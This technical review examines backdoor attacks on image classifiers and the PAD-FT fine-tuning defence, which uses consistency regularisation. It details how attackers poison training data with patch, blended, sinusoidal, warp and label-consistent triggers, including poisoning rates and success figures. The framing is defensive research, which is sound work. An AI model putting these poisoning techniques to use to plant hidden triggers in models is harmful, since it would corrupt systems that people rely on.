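# Consistency regularisation under image augmentation as a defence against backdoors when fine-tuning an image classifier

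## Backdoored classifiers and repair by fine-tuning

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is a learned link from a hidden pattern in the picture, called the trigger, to a label chosen by an attacker, called the target class. The classifier works normally on pictures without the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the first demonstrations. It addressed the risk to people who send training out to a cloud provider or download a trained network because training takes weeks of computing. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without access to the training process, by adding doctored pictures to a dataset that someone else later trains on.

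In many repairs, the owner fine-tunes the finished network, which means training it a little further on a small set of images, hoping to remove the backdoor and keep the useful behaviour. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) also trains the classifier to give the same prediction for an image and for a flipped, brightened or contrast-changed copy of it.

### From a poisoned cat to a wrong prediction

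Most experiments in this area use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose an attacker takes a training picture of a cat, overwrites a 3×3 pixel square in the bottom right corner with a black-and-white pattern, and changes the label to "aeroplane". She does the same to pictures of dogs, ships and frogs until she has poisoned 500 images, a poisoning rate of 1%.

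Training adjusts the network's weights to make a total penalty small. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that total into two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}), t)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ is the penalty for disagreeing with the given label, $y$ is the true class, $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The training procedure runs over a single list of images and treats both parts alike. To make the second part small, the network has to output "aeroplane" for an image that looks just like a cat, while thousands of clean cat images train it to output "cat". The patch is the only feature that appears in all the poisoned images, whether they show cats, dogs or ships, and in no clean image. So the network learns to treat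 the patch as evidence for "aeroplane" that outweighs everything else in the picture.

At test time the attacker photographs a different cat, and the network classifies it correctly. When she adds the patch to the corner of the photo, the network classifies it as an aeroplane. The patch has the same effect on a photo of a lorry or a horse.

In Gu and colleagues' first experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing such a network on held-out images will not reveal the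 backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger.

### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and its floor

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Suppose the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier labels 9,200 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. A tester then stamps the patch on the 9,000 test images that do not show aeroplanes, and the classifier labels 8,820 of them as aeroplanes, so the attack success rate is 98%. A good repair lowers the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy near 92%.

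Even a perfect repair, after which the patch has no effect, does not reduce the attack success rate to zero, because the classifier still makes ordinary mistakes. If it misclassifies 90 of 9,000 other images as aeroplanes, the attacker's target class, the rate is 1%. If the tester also stamps the patch on the 1,000 real aeroplanes in the test set, and the classifier correctly recognises 920 of them, those 920 also count as successes for the attacker. The rate for the same classifier is then 1,010 out of 10,000, or 10.1%.

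With $K$ classes of equal size the two versions are related by

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{r}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) A_{\text{others}}$$

where $A_{\text{others}}$ leaves the target-class images out, $A_{\text{all}}$ counts them, and $r$ is the share of triggered target-class images that the classifier puts in the target class. If $r$ is close to 1, the floor of $A_{\text{all}}$ is about $1/K$: 10% on ten classes and 1% on a hundred. The choice hardly matters for a working backdoor (98% turns into roughly 98.2%), but it matters a great deal for judging a repair. A reported 10% on ten classes may be a complete success, or it may mean that 900 of 9,000 images still end up where the attacker wants them.

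Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude images of the target class from the attack success rate, as do Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Xu and colleagues define the rate on a test set in which every image carries the trigger, and don't say whether they exclude images of the target class. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) don't mention an exclusion in *Trap and Replace* either, but they almost certainly made one. They report a rate of 0.74% on CIFAR-10 for an attack aimed at the aeroplane class. If they had counted the real aeroplanes, which make up a tenth of the test set, the repaired classifier could have recognised at most 7.4% of them with the trigger on, although its clean accuracy was 84%.

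### The triggers that recur in the experiments

The corner patch is the oldest trigger, and researchers usually call it BadNets, after the paper. It replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

A blended trigger is a faint overlay that covers the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, computed the blended image as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original image, $k$ is a second picture (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise) and $\alpha$ sets how visible the second picture is. In a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images could be enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

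SIG adds sinusoidal stripes to images. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$ to every pixel in column $j$ of a traffic-sign image $m$ pixels wide, with strength $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$ waves across the image. They put the stripes only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label is correct and checking the labels will not reveal the attack. In return, the attacker must alter more images. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the signal.

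Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a warp as the trigger instead of adding content to the image. They draw random displacements on a coarse grid and interpolate between them to make a smooth warping field, then shift the pixels of every poisoned image along that same field. The attacker also controls training, and shows the network some images with a different warp and the correct label so that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network reached 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate.

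Label-consistent attacks use a patch again but, like SIG, keep the labels correct. Turner and colleagues first added a patch to ordinary target-class images, but even at 25% poisoning only one class passed 50% attack success. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape gains little from learning the patch. They therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly before adding the patch, so that a person still sees a bird but a network finds the patch easier to learn than the shape.

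### What the defender can work with

The defender has the trained network and its weights, and can run it and train it further. She does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether there is a backdoor. Her data varies between papers. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) give her a validation set that the attacker never touched. Wang and colleagues say such a clean set is usually 10% of the size of the training data, but they use 5% on CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images. In PAD-FT she has no trusted images and must select likely clean ones from the poisoned training set.

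She can also choose which part of the network to change. All layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer, called the classification layer, is linear. It multiplies the features by a weight matrix $w$ to get one score per class, $w^T\phi(x)$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the original training on the defender's images using only the supervised loss, which penalises predictions that disagree with the given label. It can update every layer, or freeze the feature extractor and update only the classification layer, which takes far less computation.

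### Why the backdoor often survives

The supervised loss depends only on the network's outputs for clean images. A backdoored network already classifies these well, so the loss starts low, and removing the backdoor would not change it. Many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning images equally well, some with the backdoor and some without, and fine-tuning starts from one that has it.

In some networks this can be traced to single neurons. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in a face-recognition and a speech-recognition network. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs zero when its input is negative. If it outputs zero on every fine-tuning image, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, so the supervised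 loss doesn't change them. (Weight decay, which many training recipes use to shrink weights, can still reduce them slowly.) Liu and colleagues deleted neurons in order of how little they responded to clean images, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces and from 77% to 13% for speech, but only from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

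Backdoors do not always rely on dormant neurons, however. Liu and colleagues themselves built an attack that puts clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that this overlap can also arise without an attack designed to produce it. When the same kind of face-recognition network was trained with different settings, its backdoor neurons also responded to clean images, and the pruning defence failed.

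The broadest test of ordinary fine-tuning among these papers comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At 10% and above, fine-tuning worked against patch and overlay triggers. Updating the classification layer alone brought the attack success rate below 5% and cost at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy. At low rates it mostly did not work. These are their attack success rates at 1% poisoning:

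| Attack | Before repair | Classification layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% |
| Label-consistent | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern for each image) | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% |

Min and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions to find out why the attacker does better by poisoning less. In a network with 10% poisoning, the images with the Blended trigger formed a cluster of their own. At 1%, they were mixed in with real images of the target class. If a triggered cat has nearly the same features as a real aeroplane, then $w^T\phi(x)$ is nearly the same for both, so any classification layer that gets the aeroplane right will get the cat wrong. This part of the explanation is convincing, but the part about 10% poisoning is weaker. A separate cluster makes it possible for a new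 last layer to treat triggered cats differently, but it does not explain why training on clean images alone should make the layer do so.

Another of their experiments is better evidence than the plots. They replaced the classification layer with random weights, froze it, and trained only the feature extractor, which forced the features to move. Averaged over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, this reduced the attack success rate from 89.94% to 15.11%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of all layers reduced it to 74.36%. Training only the feature extractor also lowered clean accuracy by almost three points.

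Wang and colleagues' results suggest that repairing only the last layer can fail even when the poisoning rate is high. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained the network with an extra task, reconstructing the input image, that was meant to keep the backdoor out of the early layers. When they then retrained only the last layer from scratch on clean images, attack success rates for four triggers stayed between 96% and 99.99%. One of the four was Blended, which Min and colleagues had removed at the same poisoning rate by tuning the same layer. The two teams used different networks and trained their feature extractors differently, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

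### Matching predictions as an extra demand

Xu and colleagues propose keeping the supervised loss and adding a consistency loss, which uses augmented copies of images. An augmentation changes an image but not what it shows. For example, a picture of a cat from the fine-tuning set still shows a cat after it is flipped left to right or its brightness or contrast is changed. The supervised loss penalises a prediction that disagrees with the label "cat", and the consistency loss penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the augmented copy, whatever the label is. Fine-tuning reduces a weighted sum of the two losses, and in PAD-FT it changes only the classification layer.

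Consistency regularisation doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. Xu and colleagues expect that training the classifier to make matching predictions on an image and its augmented copy will make it more robust against backdoors. The idea is appealing because a flipped image of a cat still shows the same ears and whiskers, but a patch in the bottom right corner moves to the bottom left, where it may no longer set off the backdoor.

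## The consistency loss and how it joins the supervised loss

Xu and colleagues borrowed the consistency loss from semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Labels are expensive and photographs are cheap, so the aim there is to learn something from pictures that nobody has labelled. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, the paper that Xu and colleagues cite, started from the fact that a network often gives different outputs when the same image goes through it twice. The training code may crop or rotate the image at random, and dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass. The image still has only one true class, so the outputs ought to agree. Sajjadi and colleagues sent each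 image through the network four or five times and penalised the squared difference between every pair of outputs:

$$\sum_{j<k} \left\| f^j(T^j(x)) - f^k(T^k(x)) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $T^j$ is the random change made to the image before pass $j$, and $f^j$ is the network's output on that pass. The formula contains no label, so it can be computed for any image, labelled or not.

The consistency loss helped most when labels were scarce. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the error rate fell from 12.25% to 6.03% with 1% of the labels, but barely changed with all of them, from 2.28% to 2.22%. In these runs the randomness came from inside the network, and Sajjadi and colleagues added a second loss that pushes each output towards a single class. They also tested random shifts, flips and colour noise on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. With 10% of the labels,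 the share of images whose true class was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 45.91% to 39.84%.

In PAD-FT, every image in the fine-tuning set has a label. Sajjadi and colleagues found that the consistency loss improved accuracy least in this case, but Xu and colleagues use the loss to defend against backdoors.

### PAD-FT's two equations

Xu and colleagues define the consistency loss as

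$$\mathcal{L}_{CR} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_c} \ell_{CE}\big(\sigma(\bar F(\gamma(x))),\; \sigma(\bar F(x))\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}_c$ is the fine-tuning set and $N_c$ is the number of images in it. $\gamma(x)$ is the augmented copy of image $x$. $\bar F$ is the network, with a bar because an earlier step of PAD-FT caps its unusually large activations. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns the network's class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. $\ell_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy. If $p$ stands for the probabilities on the original image and $q$ for those on the augmented copy, it equals

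$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

This is large when $q$ is small for a class to which $p$ gives a high probability, so the order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Xu and colleagues write the prediction first and the label second in their supervised loss. Their consistency loss puts the original image's output second, so that output is the target and the augmented copy's output is the prediction.

The full fine-tuning loss is a weighted average:

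$$\mathcal{L}_{FT} = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_c} \ell_{SCE}(x, y; \bar F) + (1-\beta)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{CR}$$

The first term is the supervised loss on the original images, and it uses symmetric cross-entropy instead of standard cross-entropy. The parameter $\beta$ is set to 0.5.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced symmetric cross-entropy for datasets in which some labels are wrong. The ordinary cross-entropy for an image with label $y$ is $-\ln p_y$, which grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. If an image is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. At a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8. When the label is wrong and the network is right, this large loss pushes the network to learn the mistake. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term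 with the label and the prediction swapped. The label gives probability zero to all classes but one, so the swapped term contains $\ln 0$, which the paper replaces with a negative constant $A$. The term then simplifies to $-A(1 - p_y)$. With $A = -4$, the paper's usual choice, it never exceeds 4.

The swapped term provably tolerates uniformly random label errors. For any prediction, the term's values over all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant, $-(K-1)A$, so random labels raise the loss of every classifier equally and do not change which one is best. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 with 60% random labels, accuracy was 80.07% with the symmetric loss and 66.62% with the ordinary one. With correct labels, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 89.28% and 89.26%. A defender whose fine-tuning set is clean should therefore expect little benefit from the symmetric loss. The proof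 doesn't cover poisoned labels, because an attacker doesn't assign labels at random.

PAD-FT weights the two terms equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). Xu and colleagues cite Wang, Ma and colleagues for this value, but the earlier paper's main experiments used different weights. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Ma and colleagues mostly used 0.1 for the ordinary term and 1.0 for the swapped one, and on CIFAR-100 they used 6.0 and 0.1. They also found that larger weights on the ordinary term, including 0.5, tended to make the network overfit wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues do not give their value of $A$.

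### One image through the loss

Suppose there are three classes, and the network outputs $(0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$ on an image and $(0.60, 0.30, 0.10)$ on its augmented copy. Both predictions favour the first class, but the second is less sure of it. The consistency loss is

$$-(0.90 \ln 0.60 + 0.07 \ln 0.30 + 0.03 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.613$$

If the first class is the label and $A = -4$, the supervised loss is $0.5 \times 0.105 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.253$. The total with $\beta = 0.5$ is about 0.433, most of it from the consistency loss.

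Not all of the 0.613 measures disagreement, though. A cross-entropy always splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p\|q)$$

The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, here 0.386, measures how uncertain the original output is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$, here 0.227, measures how far the augmented output is from the original one. So if the two outputs were identical, both $(0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$, the loss would still be 0.386. The loss reaches zero only when both outputs put all their probability on the same class.

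Whether this matters for training depends on a detail called stop-gradient. Training code works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves the weights accordingly. With a stop-gradient on the original output, the code treats $p$ as a fixed list of numbers during that calculation. The entropy is then a constant, so it has no influence on the update, and only the augmented output moves towards the target. (The original output changes a little anyway, since both outputs come from the same weights, and the next step uses the new value as its target.)

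Without a stop-gradient, training can also lower the loss by changing $p$, most easily by making it more confident. If the original output moves to $(1, 0, 0)$ while the augmented one stays where it is, the loss falls from 0.613 to 0.511, even though the divergence between the two outputs rises from 0.227 to 0.511.

If a repair trains only the classification layer, an even simpler shortcut is to double all the weights in that layer (and its biases, if it has any), which doubles every class score. The original output becomes roughly $(0.993, 0.006, 0.001)$, the augmented one $(0.783, 0.196, 0.022)$, and the consistency loss falls from 0.613 to 0.257. The divergence barely changes, at 0.212. No image changes its predicted class, with or without a trigger, so the backdoor works as before. Doubling also lowers the supervised loss on correctly classified images, so a falling loss during fine-tuning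 is poor evidence that the backdoor has changed.

Xu and colleagues mention no stop-gradient in either their equations or their step-by-step algorithm. Their code may have used one, since researchers often omit it from the formula for such losses. As written, their loss penalises both disagreement and low confidence.

The confidence part is not necessarily a flaw. Sajjadi and colleagues added their second loss to encourage confidence, because two outputs can agree without being a usable prediction. FixMatch, a later semi-supervised method, gets confident targets by using a threshold. As described in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022), the network first classifies a mildly augmented image. If its highest probability exceeds the threshold, the method takes that class as a hard label and trains the network to predict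 it on a strongly augmented copy. With a threshold of 0.95, the example above would contribute nothing, because its highest probability is 0.90.

### Other measures of disagreement

The split into entropy and divergence suggests an obvious alternative, which is to use the divergence alone. With a stop-gradient on the original output this makes no difference, since the two losses differ by a constant. Without one they pull the original output in opposite directions: the cross-entropy makes it more confident, and the divergence moves it towards the less confident augmented output. *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) lists the divergence among the usual choices, along with cosine similarity and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each output with the average of the two and so doesn't depend on their order. Squared distance is the choice closest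 to Sajjadi and colleagues' original. Here are the values for the worked example and for two changes to it:

| Measure | Outputs as in the example | Original output moved to (1, 0, 0) | Both outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.613 | 0.511 | 0.386 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.227 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.064 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Squared distance | 0.148 | 0.260 | 0 |

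Only the cross-entropy falls when the outputs move apart, and only the cross-entropy stays above zero when they agree.

The loss can also compare the features $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(\gamma(x))$, one layer earlier. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) recommends the squared distance between these features. Contrastive methods also use features, pulling those of two copies of one image together and pushing those of different images apart. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) applies a contrastive loss to backdoored networks that match images with captions.

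A consistency loss on features would have no effect in PAD-FT, because the feature extractor $\phi$ is frozen during fine-tuning and changing the classification layer cannot reduce the distance between the feature vectors of an image $x$ and its augmented copy $\gamma(x)$. The loss therefore has to compare outputs. For a class with weight vector $w$, the two scores differ by $w^T(\phi(\gamma(x)) - \phi(x))$. Fine-tuning can shrink this difference only by making $w$ less sensitive to the directions in which the augmentation moves the features.

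### Compared with training on augmented images and their labels

Most image classifiers already train on flipped and brightened images. Training usually gives each augmented copy the original's label and applies the supervised loss to it. This also teaches the network to classify a flipped cat as a cat, so it isn't obvious why a defender should add a separate consistency loss.

*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) mathematically compares consistency regularisation with training on augmented copies under the same labels, starting with linear regression. In a simplified case, a linear model has two inputs, a shape measurement $s$ and a brightness $b$, and only the shape determines the right answer. The augmentation doubles $b$. If the model must give the same output for $(s, b)$ and $(s, 2b)$, its weight on brightness has to be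 zero. Training on both copies with the same label doesn't guarantee this, because label noise may happen to correlate with brightness in a small sample, and a nonzero weight on brightness then lowers the total loss. The advantage of consistency depends on the augmentation. If it turns $b$ into $-b$ instead, the effects of brightness cancel across the two copies and both approaches give a weight of zero.

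The general result has the same form. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $N$ the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise and $d_{aug}$ the number of dimensions that the augmentations disturb. If the augmentations never change the right answer, the expected excess error is

$$\frac{(d - d_{aug})\,\sigma^2}{N} \quad\text{with consistency,}\qquad \frac{(d - d_{aug} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \quad\text{with augmented labels,}$$

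where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{aug}$ and depends on the kind of augmentation. One of Yang and colleagues' examples has 30 dimensions, 50 training examples and a noise variance of 1. If the augmentations disturb 25 dimensions, the error with consistency is 0.1, and the error with augmented labels is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

They also considered augmentations that sometimes change the right answer. Training on augmented images with their original labels then teaches the model wrong answers, and the resulting error does not go away with more data. Consistency regularisation with a well-chosen finite weight avoids this because it uses labels only for the original images.

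Linear theory usually describes deep networks poorly, but it describes PAD-FT's last step fairly well, since that step trains a linear layer on fixed features. The main gap is that Yang and colleagues study errors on ordinary data, while a backdoor causes errors on images that contain its trigger. A repair could remove all sensitivity to brightness without affecting the response to a trigger patch.

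Wang, Huang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 69.40% with augmented labels and 70.56% with consistency at the best weight. The gain was larger with one augmented copy per image (67.92% against 70.06%) and smaller with fifteen (69.30% against 70.31%). These differences are modest, but they add that a network trained without a consistency loss may be just as accurate and still have learned less invariance, which arguably matters more to a defender than accuracy does.

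In PAD-FT the difference may be smaller still. With cross-entropy, the push on each score of the augmented image is the current probability minus the target. In the worked example, the consistency target $(0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$ gives $(-0.30, 0.23, 0.07)$, where a negative number means that training raises the score. The label $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(-0.40, 0.30, 0.10)$. If the network gave the labelled class a probability of 0.99 on the original image, the consistency push would be about $(-0.39, 0.29, 0.10)$, almost the same as the label's. PAD-FT fills its fine-tuning set with the images that have the lowest supervised loss in each class, which are images where the network already gives the label a high probability. For most of them, the consistency loss should therefore act much like ordinary training on augmented images. Xu and colleagues do not report a run with plain augmentation in its place,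 so any benefit in their results might have come from the augmentation alone.

### Too little weight, too much, and collapse

Many papers, including Yang and colleagues', add the consistency loss with a weight of its own, as supervised loss plus $\lambda$ times consistency loss. PAD-FT's weighted average is nearly the same thing, because

$$\beta S + (1-\beta) C = \beta\left(S + \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, C\right)$$

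where $S$ is the supervised loss and $C$ the consistency loss. The ratio is $\lambda = (1-\beta)/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The factor $\beta$ in front rescales the whole loss, which in plain gradient descent acts like a smaller step size. The forms differ at one extreme: with $\beta = 0$ the supervised loss disappears, while no finite $\lambda$ can remove it.

Yang and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the weight:

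| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ with the same ratio | Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62.82% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 68.63% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 70.56% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 70.52% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 68.65% |

The network sees no augmented images at $\lambda = 0$. Accuracy is already falling by $\lambda = 20$, which under Yang and colleagues' theory would happen because augmentations occasionally change what the picture shows. They got a similar drop by making the augmentations stronger. With ten successive random transformations, consistency at $\lambda = 10$ reached 68.95%, below the 69.66% from training on augmented images with their labels. The best $\lambda$ here doesn't indicate the best $\beta$ for PAD-FT, because Yang and colleagues' consistency loss was a distance between predictions, on a different scale from PAD-FT's cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues report results only for $\beta = 0.5$.

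With far too much weight on the consistency loss, the network can collapse into giving the same output for every image, since that is perfectly consistent. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a small weight has no effect and a large one pushes all images towards a single internal representation. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), Laine and Aila raised the weight slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, because with a faster rise the network easily got stuck in a state where it no longer classified anything meaningfully.

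The kind of collapse depends on the loss. The divergence and the squared distance are zero for any constant output, including equal probabilities for all classes. PAD-FT's cross-entropy without a stop-gradient is zero for a constant output only if one class gets all the probability, such as "frog" for every picture. That classifier would have a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and, if the attacker's target class is "aeroplane", an attack success rate of zero. A low attack success rate therefore means little if clean accuracy has also fallen.

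Stop-gradient is best known for preventing collapse. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), Chen and He trained a network without labels to match two augmented copies of each ImageNet picture. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed the stop-gradient, the outputs became constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. Training also failed when they kept the stop-gradient but removed a small extra network that processes one of the two outputs before the comparison. PAD-FT has no such extra network, so a stop-gradient would probably not prevent collapse if PAD-FT were trained without labels.

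The labels prevent collapse in PAD-FT. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) studied training in which the representations of both images and classes can move. A constant output then has the lowest possible loss, and in their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and later fell as the classes drew together. They point out that this problem does not arise with fixed labels. A constant output would misclassify nine tenths of a balanced ten-class fine-tuning set, so the supervised loss would be very high. The supervised loss is close to zero when fine-tuning begins, but it rises as soon as the predictions drift from the labels. This protection would be lost only if the weight on the supervised loss were zero or close to it.

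## Which augmentations disturb a trigger

The case for the consistency loss rests on an assumption about how a backdoored network responds to changed images. Let $x$ be a clean image, $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the trigger, $\gamma$ an augmentation and $f$ the network's output. The assumption is that, for most images,

$$\| f(\gamma(\tilde{x})) - f(\tilde{x}) \| \;>\; \| f(\gamma(x)) - f(x) \|$$

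The defence assumes that a flip or a change of brightness alters the network's response to the trigger more than its response to the object in the image, such as a cat or a ship. Several teams have tested versions of this assumption, mostly to filter suspicious images rather than to repair networks. It holds well for augmentations that move the trigger, but mostly fails for changes in brightness and contrast. When those changes are strong, they alter the response to the object more than the response to the trigger.

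### A patch in the wrong place

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after poisoning a quarter of the training images with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The later layers evidently depend on where the square is, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. When the square stayed in its corner, darkening its grey pixels made the attack much weaker, but lightening them made no difference.

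A defender can't move a trigger that she doesn't know about, but she can transform the whole image before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried this without changing the networks at all. They flipped each test image left to right, or shrank it by four pixels and placed it at random inside a black border, or changed its brightness or contrast by a random factor (at most 40% up or down). These are the attack success rates for ResNet-34, a 34-layer network:

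| Trigger | Unchanged | Flip | Shrink | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint corner patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 92.6% | 96.4% |

Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, and shrinking lowered it by about three. Li and colleagues call the faint patch "Blended", but it is a small square at 20% opacity rather than an overlay on the whole image, so these results are weak evidence about full overlays. The label-consistent attack's trigger is symmetric, so flipping did not weaken it. Shrinking by only two pixels was less reliable, leaving attack success rates of 14.9% for the corner patch on ResNet-34 and 67.1% for the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, an older network.

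Random noise gave the most lopsided result. With a standard deviation of 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, ResNet-34 classified only 36.4% of clean images correctly, while the corner patch still worked on 100% of the triggered ones. Noise is therefore a poor fit for the consistency loss, which relies on augmentations that disrupt the trigger but leave the object recognisable.

Suppose the network gives a triggered cat a 99% probability of "aeroplane" and a 1% probability of "cat". If a brightened copy gets the same probabilities, PAD-FT's cross-entropy is 0.056, all of which comes from the prediction's entropy rather than disagreement between the copies. If a flipped copy gets 99% for "cat" and 1% for "aeroplane", the loss is 4.56. So even if this triggered image were in the fine-tuning set, brightening it would produce almost no penalty, whereas flipping it would produce a large one.

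### Rotation separates poisoned images from clean ones

The strongest support for the assumption comes from an experiment that compares features instead of predictions. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, define the sensitivity of an image as

$$\Delta(x) = \| \phi(x) - \phi(\tau(x)) \|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $\tau$ is a rotation combined with an affine transformation (one that can shift, scale or shear the picture). This is the squared feature distance from the previous section, but here it only sorts images and trains nothing.

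They first train a network on the whole poisoned dataset for a few epochs, so that it picks up the backdoor. Then they compute $\Delta$ for every training image and rank the results. The 20% of images with the smallest values count as clean and the 5% with the largest as poisoned, and the other 75% stay undecided. Chen and colleagues report that the precision of both groups was nearly 100% in most cases. (Their removal method, D-BR, then trains the network on the two groups in opposite directions.)

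With a poisoning rate of 10%, a random selection would be 90% clean, so high precision in the clean group isn't very impressive. High precision in the poisoned group is more impressive, because a random selection would reach only 10%. But on CIFAR-10 that group has 2,500 images and the attacker has poisoned 5,000, so it can contain at most half of the poisoned images. High precision in this group means that the most sensitive images are nearly all poisoned, but some poisoned images may still be less sensitive than some clean ones.

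Chen and colleagues explain that the network overfits to the trigger because it looks much the same in every poisoned image, while the objects vary. In their plots, poisoned images sit together in feature space before the rotation and close to their true classes after it. Rotating a triggered cat image therefore moves it from the "aeroplane" region to the "cat" region, whereas a clean cat image stays among other cats. On this account, $\Delta$ is large because the rotation disables the trigger, so an augmentation that leaves the trigger working would not produce such a large $\Delta$.

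The tests covered patches, overlays, stripes and label-consistent attacks, so the result is not limited to small squares. Chen and colleagues excluded attacks in which the attacker controls training, such as WaNet's warp. Their $\tau$ also omits the augmentations that PAD-FT relies on, which are flips and changes of brightness or contrast.

### Amplified pixels have the opposite effect

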